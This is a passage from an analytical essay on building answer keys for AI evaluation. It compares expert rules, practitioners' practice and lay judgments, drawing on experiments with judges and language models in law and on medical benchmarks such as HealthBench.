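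The scores don't show how many of the sentences are conflict items, because no panel of ordinary speakers judged them. Two other linguists checked each sentence, but they could see its label and the author's explanation. Burkert and colleagues tried to choose languages in which educated speakers broadly agree about what is correct, which should limit the problem. Asking such speakers to judge the sentences without the labels would show whether this worked, and would separate the errors that everyone notices from those that only the authority objects to.

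The question to the model could also name the standard. M-GATE asks whether a sentence has "any grammar or spelling issues", and someone who thinks "If I was rich" is normal English could reasonably say no. Asking whether the sentence follows the rules of formal written English would make it clear that the model's answer is graded against the authority's.

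## Scoring legal answers: the rule, the judge or the public

Legal rules get their authority from whoever enacted them, much like the rules of a language academy. But judges have to apply them, and they don't always do what the text seems to require. Many legal rules also depend on what an ordinary person would understand or expect. The same legal question can therefore have three answer keys, based on the codified rule, judges' practice and the public's judgment.

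### Precedent and sympathy in a war crimes appeal

It is hard to tell from real cases how closely judges follow the rules, because no two cases have the same facts and most disputes end without a published opinion. *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) avoided this problem by giving 31 US federal judges a real appeal with two details changed. The defendant, a senior military figure, had supported an army that committed atrocities during the wars in the former Yugoslavia, and a trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting war crimes. The question on appeal was whether prosecutors had to prove that he had directed his support specifically at the crimes.

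Some judges read an earlier tribunal decision that supported the conviction, and the others read one that supported reversing it. The defendant was either a man who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or one who mocked the tribunal. His attitude wasn't supposed to matter to the legal question.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) ran each of the four versions 25 times on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They compared its decisions with those of the judges and of 91 law students who had done the same experiment. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences the paper reports.

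| Defendant | Precedent supports | GPT-4o | Students | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | conviction | 100% | 91% | 40% |
| Sympathetic | reversal | 80% | 60% | 83% |
| Unsympathetic | conviction | 96% | 92% | 100% |
| Unsympathetic | reversal | 72% | 61% | 88% |

GPT-4o and the students upheld the conviction more often when precedent supported it, and the defendant's attitude made little difference to them. Precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, who upheld the conviction 93% of the time when the defendant was unsympathetic and 56% of the time when he was sympathetic.

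GPT-4o didn't strictly follow precedent, though. It upheld the conviction about three-quarters of the time when precedent supported reversal, and Posner and Saran suspect that it leaned toward agreeing with the lower court. The precedent was also only persuasive, so the judges could lawfully reject it, and an answer key that marked them wrong for doing so would be stricter than the law.

The judges' figures are also shaky, because only 31 judges were divided among four versions, about eight to each. They upheld the sympathetic man's conviction twice as often when precedent was against it as when precedent supported it, which no theory of judging predicts. Three judges voted to reverse after writing explanations that supported the conviction. Judging from the percentages, only about eight judges voted to reverse, so a few slips like these could explain much of the apparent sympathy.

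None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written explanations, so a developer who wants to record judges' practice has to choose between their votes and their reasons. A model trained on votes may learn the influence of sympathy, along with the judges' mistakes. A model trained on published opinions will mostly learn the legal arguments that judges offer for their votes, which Posner and Saran gave as one reason for not fine-tuning GPT-4o on opinions.

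The researchers tried two prompts to make GPT-4o's votes more like those of judges, but neither could replace asking judges. The first told the model that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account. GPT-4o often acknowledged the defendant's work for reconciliation, then dismissed it as irrelevant. The second asked it to predict how 25 federal judges would vote, and it predicted 17 or 18 votes for the conviction in every version.

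### A car accident between two states

Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a more routine case. A woman suffered severe injuries in an accident while her friend was driving, and a court valued her pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Both friends lived in one state, Kansas or Nebraska, and the accident happened in the other. Kansas limited such damages to $250,000 and Nebraska had no limit, so the amount she could recover depended on which state's law applied.

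The answer depended on where the judge sat. Wyoming courts follow a fixed rule and apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota courts use a more flexible test and apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to be the state where both friends lived. They also varied which friend was more sympathetic by changing details such as whether someone worked as a paramedic or dealt drugs.

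Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave GPT-5 the same materials 25 times for each of the eight versions. GPT-5 reached the expected answer all 200 times, while the judges reached it 52% of the time. Sympathy had no detectable effect on GPT-5 or the judges.

The 52% hides a large difference between the two states. The percentages in the paper imply that only 13 of the judges sat in Wyoming:

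| | Judges | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming's fixed rule | 10 of 13 (77%) | 100% | 0% |
| South Dakota's flexible test | 22 of 48 (46%) | 100% | 100% |
| Overall | 32 of 61 (52%) | 100% | 50% |

GPT-4.1, an older model, had almost the same total as the judges but reached it through different decisions. It always chose the law of the state where the friends lived, whichever test applied. Judges often chose the law of the place where the accident happened, even in South Dakota.

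Posner and Saran doubt that the South Dakota test has only one right answer. Under the legal text that the state's courts adopted, the state where both parties live is only "likely" to have the most significant relationship, and judges may also consider where the injury happened. One judge chose Kansas law because the accident, the car rental and the plaintiff's hospital treatment all happened there. If that was a legitimate use of the test, it should not have been scored as an error. The only clear errors would then be those of three judges in Wyoming, who had 50 minutes for the case and no clerks.

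Other judges may have wanted to avoid the Kansas limit. Nebraska law was the expected answer for 54% of the judges, but 69% chose it. Posner and Saran suggest that these judges thought a badly injured person should get full compensation, whether or not she was likable. They expected this to happen more often under a flexible test, which gives judges more discretion, and the figures fit. Judges applied the limit less often than expected by 17 percentage points in South Dakota and by 8 in Wyoming, though the Wyoming gap amounts to only one of the 13 judges there.

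The Kansas Supreme Court struck down the limit in 2019, soon after the judges took part in the experiment. Courts in more than a dozen states have struck down similar limits. A judge who resisted the Kansas limit in 2018 departed from the codified rule, but the law soon changed in line with that judge's position. A legal answer key therefore needs a date, and a conflict between rule and practice can be a sign that the rule is about to change.

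### Whether following the rule makes a better judge

Posner and Saran describe GPT-5 as a formalist, meaning that it decides by the legal rules alone, but they don't conclude that it is a better judge than the humans. Many legal scholars, known as legal realists, think judges also respond to fairness and to the practical effects of a ruling. Some of them think judges should, because a rule that works well in most cases can produce an injustice in a particular case. On that view, judges are doing their job properly in some of the decisions that the experiment counts as errors.

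The law students followed precedent more closely than the judges did, yet few people would prefer them as judges. Posner made this point in an April 2026 lecture that the University of Chicago Law School summarized in *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. He also argued that models learn an official account of how judges decide, because judges put that account in their opinions.

A formalist could reply that the judges' departures look more like inconsistency than wisdom. If two people have the same accident and sue in the same state, the amount they recover shouldn't depend on which judge they get. Someone who dislikes damage limits can ask the legislature to repeal them. The experiment can't settle this dispute, because it measured how often judges departed from the expected answer, not whether departing led to better results.

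Another argument for judges' practice doesn't require their decisions to be wise. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, argued in 1897 that lawyers use "the law" to mean a prediction of what courts will do. A client deciding whether to settle the accident case in South Dakota would want to know that judges split almost evenly. An answer that named only the expected state could be correct under the codified rule and still lead the client to turn down a good offer.

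### Instructions to follow law or justice

Real judges rarely have to choose between following a rule blindly and ignoring it. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, studied how people and models combine the two. They ran six experiments with short case descriptions and collected about 50,000 decisions from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, laypeople and legal professionals, including judges.

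The people weighed the rule against what seemed just in the particular case. The models largely ignored justice when told to apply the law, and disregarded the legal rules when told to be just. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents changed people's decisions but had little effect on the models'. Prompting the models to consider sympathy or to predict what judges would do made them somewhat less rigid, which is a little more than Posner and Saran achieved with GPT-4o.

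The instruction can therefore decide a model's score. A tenant might miss a lease-renewal deadline by one day because of a hospital stay. A model that enforces the deadline when the prompt mentions law, and excuses the tenant when it mentions justice, can get full marks on an answer key based on either. Neither score would show whether the model can weigh reasons against a rule as the people did, letting only strong reasons override it. Testing that requires several versions of the case, with the tenant a day, a week or a month late, and with better and worse excuses.

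The models' answers also varied much less than people's. Consistency is usually good in a judge, but a key with one answer per case gives full marks to a model that always sides with a narrow majority, as with the pizza items. If the key records how the judges split, a grader can treat a confident answer in a close case as overconfident. Katz and Zamir present their approach as a way to evaluate models on questions that have no demonstrably correct answer.

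Models can also differ sharply when a legal question leaves the choice of values open. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five AI systems advised on whether to break a contract when a better offer had come along and the other party could be fully compensated. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. The gap may not come from a difference in legal knowledge, since the law generally requires someone who breaks a contract to pay compensation but leaves open whether breaking it is a good idea. An answer key for such a question would reflect the raters' view about promises, and legal training wouldn't make them experts on that.

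### Legal tests that depend on the ordinary person

In many areas of law, the rule that legal experts apply makes the public's view the test. US courts often give the words of a statute or contract their ordinary meaning, the one that nonspecialists would understand. Negligence depends on whether a reasonable person would have been more careful, and many false-advertising cases depend on whether a label would mislead a reasonable consumer.

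At an oral argument about a law on automated phone calls, Chief Justice John Roberts suggested that polling 100 ordinary English speakers would probably be the most useful way to settle such questions of meaning. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026) quote the remark in *Prompting from the bench*. Such a poll would make ordinary raters a direct source of evidence for the legal answer. A lawyer who accepted it would be conceding that the legal rule depends on how the public understands the words, not that the public knows more law.

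These tests need different questions, and raters' answers leave something open in each:

| Legal test | A question for ordinary raters | What the answers leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary meaning | Would you call installing a trampoline "landscaping"? | Whether the contract uses the word in its everyday sense |
| Reasonable consumer | What does this label tell you about the product? | How many misled buyers are too many |
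| Reasonable person | Was the driver careless? | Whether what most people do is careful enough |

Of these standards, the reasonable person is the least like a survey average. In 1932, a US appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for storm losses because their boats had no working radios, although most of the industry did without them. Asking raters whether the owners were careless comes closer to the legal question than asking what the raters would have done, which measures only what is common. But a judge or jury may still reasonably demand more care than most people take.

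Even for ordinary meaning, a poll may not settle the case. *Against AI Jurisprudence* (Pruss and Allen, 2025) objects to replacing a judge's decision about what the law is with the combined judgments of surveyed people, or with a model's prediction of them, but leaves room for using surveys as evidence. The trampoline question in the table comes from a real insurance dispute, *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, in which the meaning of "landscaping" did not determine who won. A test item that asked "Is the contractor covered?" and used a poll about the word as its answer key could therefore have the wrong answer, even if the poll was perfect. It is safer to score the meaning of the word and the outcome of the case as separate questions.

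### When the public expects a technical meaning

The ordinary meaning test assumes that ordinary people read legal texts in an everyday way. Tobia, Slocum and Nourse (2023) tested this assumption in *Ordinary Meaning and Ordinary People*, using five studies with 4,365 people. They found that people consider what kind of text they are reading and regularly take terms in a law to have technical legal meanings.

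Someone who reads a term that way is in effect deferring to lawyers. This makes the test circular, because the experts define the word by how the public understands it, while the public relies on the experts for its meaning. This could happen with "consideration", which means thoughtfulness in conversation but in contract law means what each side gives in exchange for the other's promise. A rater who sees the word in a contract may know that it has a special meaning without knowing what that meaning is.

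An answer key could record several different things from such a rater:

- The rater's everyday sense of the word, which may be the wrong sense for a contract.
- A guess about the technical sense. This is a layperson's prediction of the experts' answer, so it adds little to asking the experts.
- A statement that the word probably has a legal meaning that the rater doesn't know. This may be the most accurate answer, but a yes-or-no question has no place for it.

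The lay majority matched the lawyers' majority on 81% of Martínez's 180 disputes, but this agreement is harder to interpret because some of the laypeople may have been trying to work out what a lawyer would say. Asking raters whether they read each term in an everyday or a technical sense would help separate those guesses from their own ordinary readings. So would giving half of them the same sentence in an ordinary setting, such as a conversation between neighbors, and comparing the answers.

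Tobia and colleagues also conclude that if the public expects technical meanings in law, being faithful to the public sometimes requires judges to use them. This matters for ordinary meaning because its supporters often defend it as democratic, or as giving the public fair notice of what the law requires. Tobia and colleagues apply the argument to *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), in which the Supreme Court held that a ban on job discrimination because of sex also covers sexual orientation and gender identity. Many people wouldn't call firing a gay man "sex discrimination" in everyday conversation. But if readers expect the phrase to have a legal meaning, a poll about its everyday meaning is weak evidence of how they understand the statute.

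When an answer key for legal terms is based on laypeople's judgments, the raters should see each term in its legal context. Their understanding of the term's everyday meaning is still worth collecting if the model will explain contracts to the people who signed them, because it shows where those people are likely to misunderstand.

### Consent obtained by deception

Ordinary people sometimes have a firm view of a legal concept that conflicts with legal scholars' view. In *Commonsense Consent* (2020), the legal scholar and psychologist Roseanna Sommers asked laypeople whether someone who agrees to something because of a lie has consented to it. Across more than two dozen scenarios, involving sex, surgery, medical research, police searches and contracts, most tended to say yes.

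Most legal scholars and philosophers think a serious deception undermines consent, because the person didn't know what they were agreeing to. The laypeople seem to have treated consent as depending more on whether the person said yes freely than on whether they knew all the facts.

The codified rules are closer to the scholars' view in some areas and to the public's in others. Contract law usually lets a deceived party cancel the deal, which fits the scholars' view fairly well. But US criminal law has mostly refused to treat sex obtained by lying as rape, and Sommers suggests that the public's concept of consent may have influenced the law here. An answer key from a panel of law professors could therefore differ from one based on court decisions, which would be closer to the public's view on some items.

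Answers to such items depend heavily on how the question is worded. A rater who says that a deceived patient consented may still think the doctor behaved terribly and should pay damages. "Did she consent?", "Was her consent legally valid?" and "Did the doctor wrong her?" can have different answers. If a developer uses answers to the first question as the answer key for the second, the model may learn to tell people who have been lied to that they have no legal claim.

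### Using models to stand in for the public

Surveys cost money, so some judges and scholars have suggested asking a language model what a word ordinarily means. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, tried this with "landscaping" in the trampoline case. He reasoned that the models had learned from an enormous range of writing, from novels to online comments, and so could predict how people normally use a word.

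Purushothama and colleagues tested the idea on 138 short insurance scenarios. About 30 of the 1,338 participants had judged each one. The researchers gave the scenarios to 15 models, including GPT-4 and several versions of Llama 3, in nine wordings. Some wordings only reversed the order of the options, from "yes or no" to "no or yes". Others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed that the person was covered, or that the person was not.

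A model that interpreted the policy consistently should have given the same verdict on a scenario each time. This happened in nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. When the question was a plain "yes or no", three models gave the same answer to all 138 scenarios.

These figures make the better models look worse than they were. GPT-4 reached the same verdict on at least eight of the nine wordings in 68 of the 138 scenarios, so much of its inconsistency came from a single wording. The hardest wording asked whether the model disagreed that someone was not covered, which would confuse many people too, and the human participants didn't have to answer all nine. But even without the four wordings that most often produced the outlying verdict, the models were unanimous on only about a third of the items, so confusing questions can't be the whole explanation.

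The researchers also compared the models' answers with the share of people who thought each claim was covered. They measured the match with R², the proportion of the variation in people's answers that a model's answers account for. The best result was 0.60, for GPT-4 with the plain "yes or no" question. Most of the other models scored far lower, even with the wording that suited each best. An R² of 0.60 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.77, slightly below the 0.83 between Martínez's lawyers and laypeople, although the items were different.

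GPT-4's answers matched the human majority on 83% of the scenarios when the cutoff between "covered" and "not covered" was chosen to fit the human data. Always answering "covered" would have matched 61%. Some of the mismatches were large. In one scenario, an artist fills a bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages the house. The policy covers damage from a sudden flow of *water* from an internal source. GPT-4 strongly favored "covered", but only 17% of people agreed.

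The evidence is mixed. A 2024 study by Engel and McAdams, which Posner and Saran cite, found that GPT's judgments about what counts as a "vehicle" in a park matched people's reasonably well. The models in both studies are also old, and Purushothama and colleagues chose mostly models with little or no post-training, to test whether reading a lot of text is enough. Their results therefore count against Newsom's reasoning more than against current models, which may well be steadier.

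Anyone who wants to use a current model this way can repeat the test with little effort by asking each question in several wordings and checking a sample of the answers against a real panel. Purushothama and colleagues warn that a party to a lawsuit could try different prompts until a model gave the answer it wanted. Someone building a lay answer key could accidentally do the same by settling on the first wording that produced sensible-looking answers.

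## Scoring medical answers: clinicians' standards or patients' judgments

Medical advice is right if it leads to better health, so in principle neither clinicians nor patients decide what is correct. But it is impractical to follow thousands of patients to see how each answer turned out, so people who build medical answer keys rely on judgment. Clinicians are well suited to make most of these judgments because they know which advice tends to help or harm. But patients know some things about an answer that clinicians can only guess at.

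Suppose a man asks a chatbot about a new blood pressure drug. He can tell whether he understood the reply, whether it addressed his concern, and whether he would rather risk dizziness or a cough. He mostly can't tell whether the dose is safe with his other medicines, or whether the reply is complete, because he would notice a missing warning only if he already knew it should be there.

### Laypeople's trust in inaccurate answers

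*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024; published in *NEJM AI* in 2025) tested how laypeople judge medical answers of varying accuracy. The researchers took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where registered doctors answer the public, and had GPT-3, a model from 2020, answer them too. Four physicians then said whether each GPT-3 answer was accurate ("yes", "maybe" or "no"), and the researchers used these ratings to label 56% of the answers high accuracy and 44% low accuracy.

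Three hundred people took part in three experiments. In one, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer, and were right about half the time. In another, 96 people rated answers without knowing the source:

| | Doctors' answers | GPT-3, high accuracy | GPT-3, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ratings calling the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (out of 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
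| Completeness and satisfaction | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

People rated the low-accuracy answers about as highly as the doctors' answers, and said they would be about as likely to follow them. One of the paper's sample questions, about whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin, suggests why. The doctor said no, because the air usually comes from a collapsed lung, which is treated with a drainage tube. GPT-3 said that the surgery might help but that "this is not guaranteed". A layperson can't tell from this calm, careful answer that the surgery is the wrong treatment.

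The physicians' labels also have problems. An answer could count as low accuracy because three of the four physicians said "maybe", even if none said it was wrong. These physicians also apparently knew that an AI had written the answers. Six other physicians who rated GPT-3's and the doctors' answers without knowing the source found no significant difference in accuracy or completeness, while physicians who knew the source rated GPT-3 much lower. Some of the "low accuracy" answers may therefore have been about as good as the doctors', in which case laypeople were right to rate them similarly.

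The doctors' writing was also easy to improve on. Some answers had typos and sentence fragments, and participants found the doctors' answers harder to understand than GPT-3's.

Even so, participants' ratings would make a poor answer key for accuracy. They called the high-accuracy answers valid a little more often than the low-accuracy ones, but the key would still count as correct most of the answers that physicians doubted. Training a model on user approval has the same problem. Newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-3, but the remaining ones may be subtler, as Reiter suggested.

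### Easy answers and complete answers

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, had five physicians and ten laypeople rate three newer models' answers to 30 questions from a medical forum on Reddit. The two groups rated different qualities, all out of 5:

| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
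| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Laypeople: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Laypeople: gives clear steps to take | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Laypeople: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

The physicians saw a large difference in completeness between the models, but laypeople trusted all three about equally. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that lay ratings hardly separated the models, which is true of trust. But laypeople ranked the models in the same order as the physicians on how clear the answers were about what to do, and in the reverse order on how easy they were to understand.

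Similarly, among ChatGPT-5's own answers, the ones that physicians considered more accurate or more complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand, with correlations of −0.37 and −0.38. The other two models showed no such pattern, and the researchers tested 45 correlations, so a couple would probably have looked significant by chance. The lay panel was also tiny, with an average age of about 25, and its members weren't asking about their own health.

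The clinicians' and laypeople's ratings were compatible. A complete answer is usually harder to read because it contains more, and the laypeople never said whether anything was missing. It is safer for developers to record the two sets of ratings separately, because in a single quality score, an answer could make up for a missing warning by being pleasant to read.

People who live with an illness may notice more than a general panel does. In *Between Knowledge and Care* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026), 21 people with type 2 diabetes in northern China rated the AI tools they had used. Their average scores out of 10 were 9.1 for convenience and 8.1 for overall satisfaction, but 5.6 for personalization and 5.1 for psychological support. Seven diabetes specialists who separately scored answers from four models also found the emotional support weak and the advice too generic.

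The specialists also found the models weak at reasoning about medication, a problem that was hardly apparent from the patients' high satisfaction. Patients had often asked about drugs and doses without knowing that other conditions or medicines could make the answer dangerous. The patients were describing their past experience, not rating the same answers as the specialists, but the results are consistent with the view that patients can judge only some aspects of a medical answer.

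### Correct answers that didn't reach the user

So far, patients seem to have a minor role, as judges of tone and clarity. The best evidence for a larger one comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026). They gave 1,298 people in the UK one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache during a night out. Participants had to say what might be wrong and choose what to do on a five-point scale from staying home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all from 2024, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

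For the answer key, three doctors agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others listed the conditions that a good answer could mention. When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one of these conditions 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group, who weren't given a model, had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people who were. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, while people did so about 43% of the time with or without a model.

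The transcripts show that information was lost in both directions. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73% of the conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. People were then barely better than chance at choosing among the models' suggestions. About 34% of the conditions that the models suggested were correct, compared with about 39% of those in people's final answers.

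The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The doctors' answer key was the same whether the models worked alone or with people. An evaluator who applied it only to the models' answers would have found them nearly perfect at naming conditions and missed the failure. Taking the patient's side here means using the doctors' key to grade what the patient ends up believing and doing. Asking patients to rate the conversation might not have revealed the problem, since someone who leaves with the wrong idea can still be satisfied.

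Tests without human participants didn't reveal how poorly people did when using the models. Models sometimes scored over 80% on medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions, even when their users scored under 20% on the study's scenarios. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people, and struggled with different scenarios.

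The test is worth repeating with real users for each new model, because newer models may ask better questions and explain themselves more clearly, and because the participants were acting out a scenario. Someone with a real headache might describe it more fully, or panic and describe it worse. A high score for a model working alone can't show whether the problem has gone away.

### Which clinicians write the key

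Clinicians often disagree about what makes an answer good. In *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (Sevgi, Antaki and colleagues, 2025), five eye doctors wrote 100 cases and a reference answer for each. AMIE, a medical AI system from Google, answered the same cases. Nine other eye doctors then compared the answers without knowing which was the AI's. Residents, who are still training as specialists, preferred the AI's answer 67% of the time. Fellows, who are further along, preferred it 55% of the time, and consultants, the most senior, 36%.

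Each level had only three doctors, so one consultant with strong preferences could explain much of the gap. Google funded the study and employs several of its authors.

Sevgi and colleagues suggest that residents liked the AI's thoroughness while consultants wanted a more focused answer. Several of the doctors complained afterwards that the AI listed too many possible diagnoses and tests. Yet when the same nine doctors scored the answers on a rubric, the AI's answers scored higher than the human ones on every criterion. The doctors found the AI's suggested tests appropriate in 89% of cases, compared with 56% for the human answers. The rubric gave its top mark for tests to a "comprehensive and appropriate" set and had no separate criterion for focus. Doctors who prefer a short answer can still give a long one more points if the rubric rewards coverage.

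The most senior doctors aren't necessarily the most accurate, either. Before they saw the AI's analysis, the residents put the correct diagnosis first in 90% of cases, the consultants in 83% and the fellows in 78%. The residents may have had an advantage because they practice general ophthalmology, while senior doctors often work in one narrow area.

Matching specialists to questions in their own field doesn't remove the disagreement. For Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, 149 US physicians in 30 specialties compared answers from four AI systems to questions that doctors had asked at work. Physicians who judged the same pair agreed 74 to 77% of the time. The weighted kappas were much lower, between 0.23 and 0.38 for four of the five qualities they rated and 0.09 for how easy the answer was to verify. (Model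 judges mostly agreed with the physicians on the best system, but not on the order of the others.)

The physicians may also have been responding to length. All four systems won more comparisons than they lost on accuracy and completeness when their answer was longer. Longer answers may have covered more, but extra length doesn't make a statement more accurate.

### How HealthBench scores an answer

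OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, is meant to make physicians' standards explicit by breaking them into small criteria. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create 5,000 medical conversations and about 48,000 grading criteria. A model grades each answer using a rubric specific to that conversation. Some criteria subtract points, and the score is the points earned divided by the total positive points available.

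The documentation for Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, an open-source version of the test, illustrates this with a woman whose doctor wants her to start insulin. She is scared of needles and worried about low blood sugar. The criteria and points below come from the documentation, while the two answers are invented:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why she needs insulin | 5 | yes | yes |
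| Explains how to monitor her safety | 7 | no | yes |
| Addresses her fear of needles | 6 | yes | no |
| Tells her to consult her doctor about doses | 4 | yes | yes |
| Makes up clinical information | −8 | no | no |
| Is too technical | −2 | no | no |
| Score | | 15/22 = 68% | 16/22 = 73% |

Answer B wins, but if the woman had set the points herself and given 10 points to her fear of needles, answer A would have won by 19/26 (73%) to 16/26 (62%). She is the best judge of how much the needles matter to her. But answer A also leaves out the warning signs of low blood sugar, and extra points for reassurance shouldn't make up for that. A rubric could fail any answer that misses an essential safety criterion and let patients set the points for the other criteria.

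Physicians set every standard in HealthBench, including the one for communication. Accuracy and completeness account for 72% of the criteria and communication quality for 8%. Another 16% concern context, such as whether the model asks for missing information. The context criteria address part of the problem that Bean and colleagues found, though they apply to the model's reply and not to what the user takes from it.

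Physicians who answered the questions without AI scored 13%, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 60%. OpenAI pointed out that doctors don't normally write chat-style replies to medical questions. The gap also reflects the difference between experts' written rules and their practice, because the rubrics list what physicians think an answer should contain, which is far more than they write.

### How often physicians agreed

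To check its model judge, OpenAI had physicians grade answers against 34 criteria that physicians broadly agreed were important. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed the resulting 60,896 judgments. Physicians split on whether the answer met the criterion in 22.5% of cases, nearly all of which had just two graders. Since they marked criteria as met 77% of the time, two graders would agree about 65% of the time by luck, and kappa comes to roughly 0.37. (OpenAI's own range for agreement between physicians, 55 to 75%, probably comes from a measure that gives the rarer "not met" verdicts equal weight.)

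The model judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, but that still leaves many individual verdicts open to dispute.

Replacing a few harsh graders wouldn't help much, because differences in physicians' overall strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts. Missing information mattered more. Other physicians had sorted some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they involved:

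| Kind of conversation | Cases where graders split |
|---|---|
| No particular uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Medicine itself has no settled answer | 13.4% |
| Information is missing or the wording is ambiguous | 28.0% |

Physicians could apparently agree on whether a reply handled an open medical question well. But when a conversation left out something like the patient's age or other medicines, each grader may have filled the gap differently. As with the reworded questions about Linda, test designers should fix the item before blaming the raters. If the test is meant to check whether a model asks for missing facts, the rubric should list the ones it must ask for.

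This wouldn't remove most of the disagreement, since these categories explained only about 3% of the variation. Some of the rest may come from individual physicians grading inconsistently. No physician graded the same case twice, but Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists read the same breast biopsies on two occasions. For one borderline diagnosis, they repeated their original reading only 53% of the time.

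### From patients' questions to clinicians' tasks

In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, which tests how well AI models help clinicians with consultations, documentation and medical research. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, about a third of the examples come from doctors deliberately looking for the models' weaknesses. OpenAI also over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5, so the scores don't show how well models handle everyday requests. GPT-5.4, running in a version of ChatGPT for clinicians, scored 59.0, compared with 43.7 for physicians with unlimited time and internet access.

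The choice between the user's standard and the expert's is much easier when the user is a clinician, because both standards then come from people who know medicine. A doctor who asks for a referral letter can judge whether it is safe and clear. A rubric written by other doctors may still miss what this doctor wanted.

However, OpenAI also uses the test to evaluate a model for the general public. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) cites HealthBench Professional, among other tests, to support the claim that GPT-5.5 Instant, which is available to free users, gives better health answers. More than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. A panel of physicians also rated the model's answers above those of other physicians on qualities that included communication and how much the answers would help someone make a health decision. Patients could have judged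 those two qualities, but the announcement doesn't mention a patient panel.

### What the law says patients should hear

Courts faced a similar choice when deciding which risks a doctor must mention before treatment. One approach goes back to *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee*, a 1957 English case. John Bolam suffered hip fractures during electroconvulsive therapy. His doctors hadn't given him a muscle relaxant or warned him about fractures. The judge told the jury that doctors aren't negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts, even if other doctors disagree. The hospital won, and English courts later applied the same test to warnings about risk.

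Under Bolam, doctors are judged by expert practice, but they can pass by siding with a respectable minority of experts. A medical answer key based on Bolam, unlike one based on the majority's verdict, would accept several answers to the same question. In the ophthalmology study, both the long answer and the focused one might qualify.

In the US case *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a surgeon had operated on a 19-year-old's back without mentioning a risk of paralysis of about 1%, and the patient ended up partly paralyzed. The court ruled that, regardless of medical custom, doctors had to disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant when deciding about the treatment. US states still differ on whether they use this standard or one based on what doctors customarily disclose.

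The UK Supreme Court adopted a similar rule in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, had a 9 to 10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician didn't usually mention this risk, because serious harm to the baby was rare and she thought women who knew would ask for a cesarean, which she believed wasn't in their interests. The shoulders did get stuck, and the baby was born with severe disabilities. The court held that doctors must disclose any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would find significant, and any risk that the doctor should know would matter to this particular patient.

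The obstetrician knew the odds far better than Montgomery did, but medical training doesn't teach anyone how to weigh a small chance of a disabled child against the drawbacks of surgery. A panel of obstetricians who also habitually didn't mention the risk would have approved an answer that left it out, and their agreement would have looked like evidence that the answer key was sound.

The courts still left the medical questions to doctors. The Bolam test continues to apply to diagnosis and treatment in the UK. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the test also determines which alternative treatments are reasonable, and so which ones a doctor must discuss.

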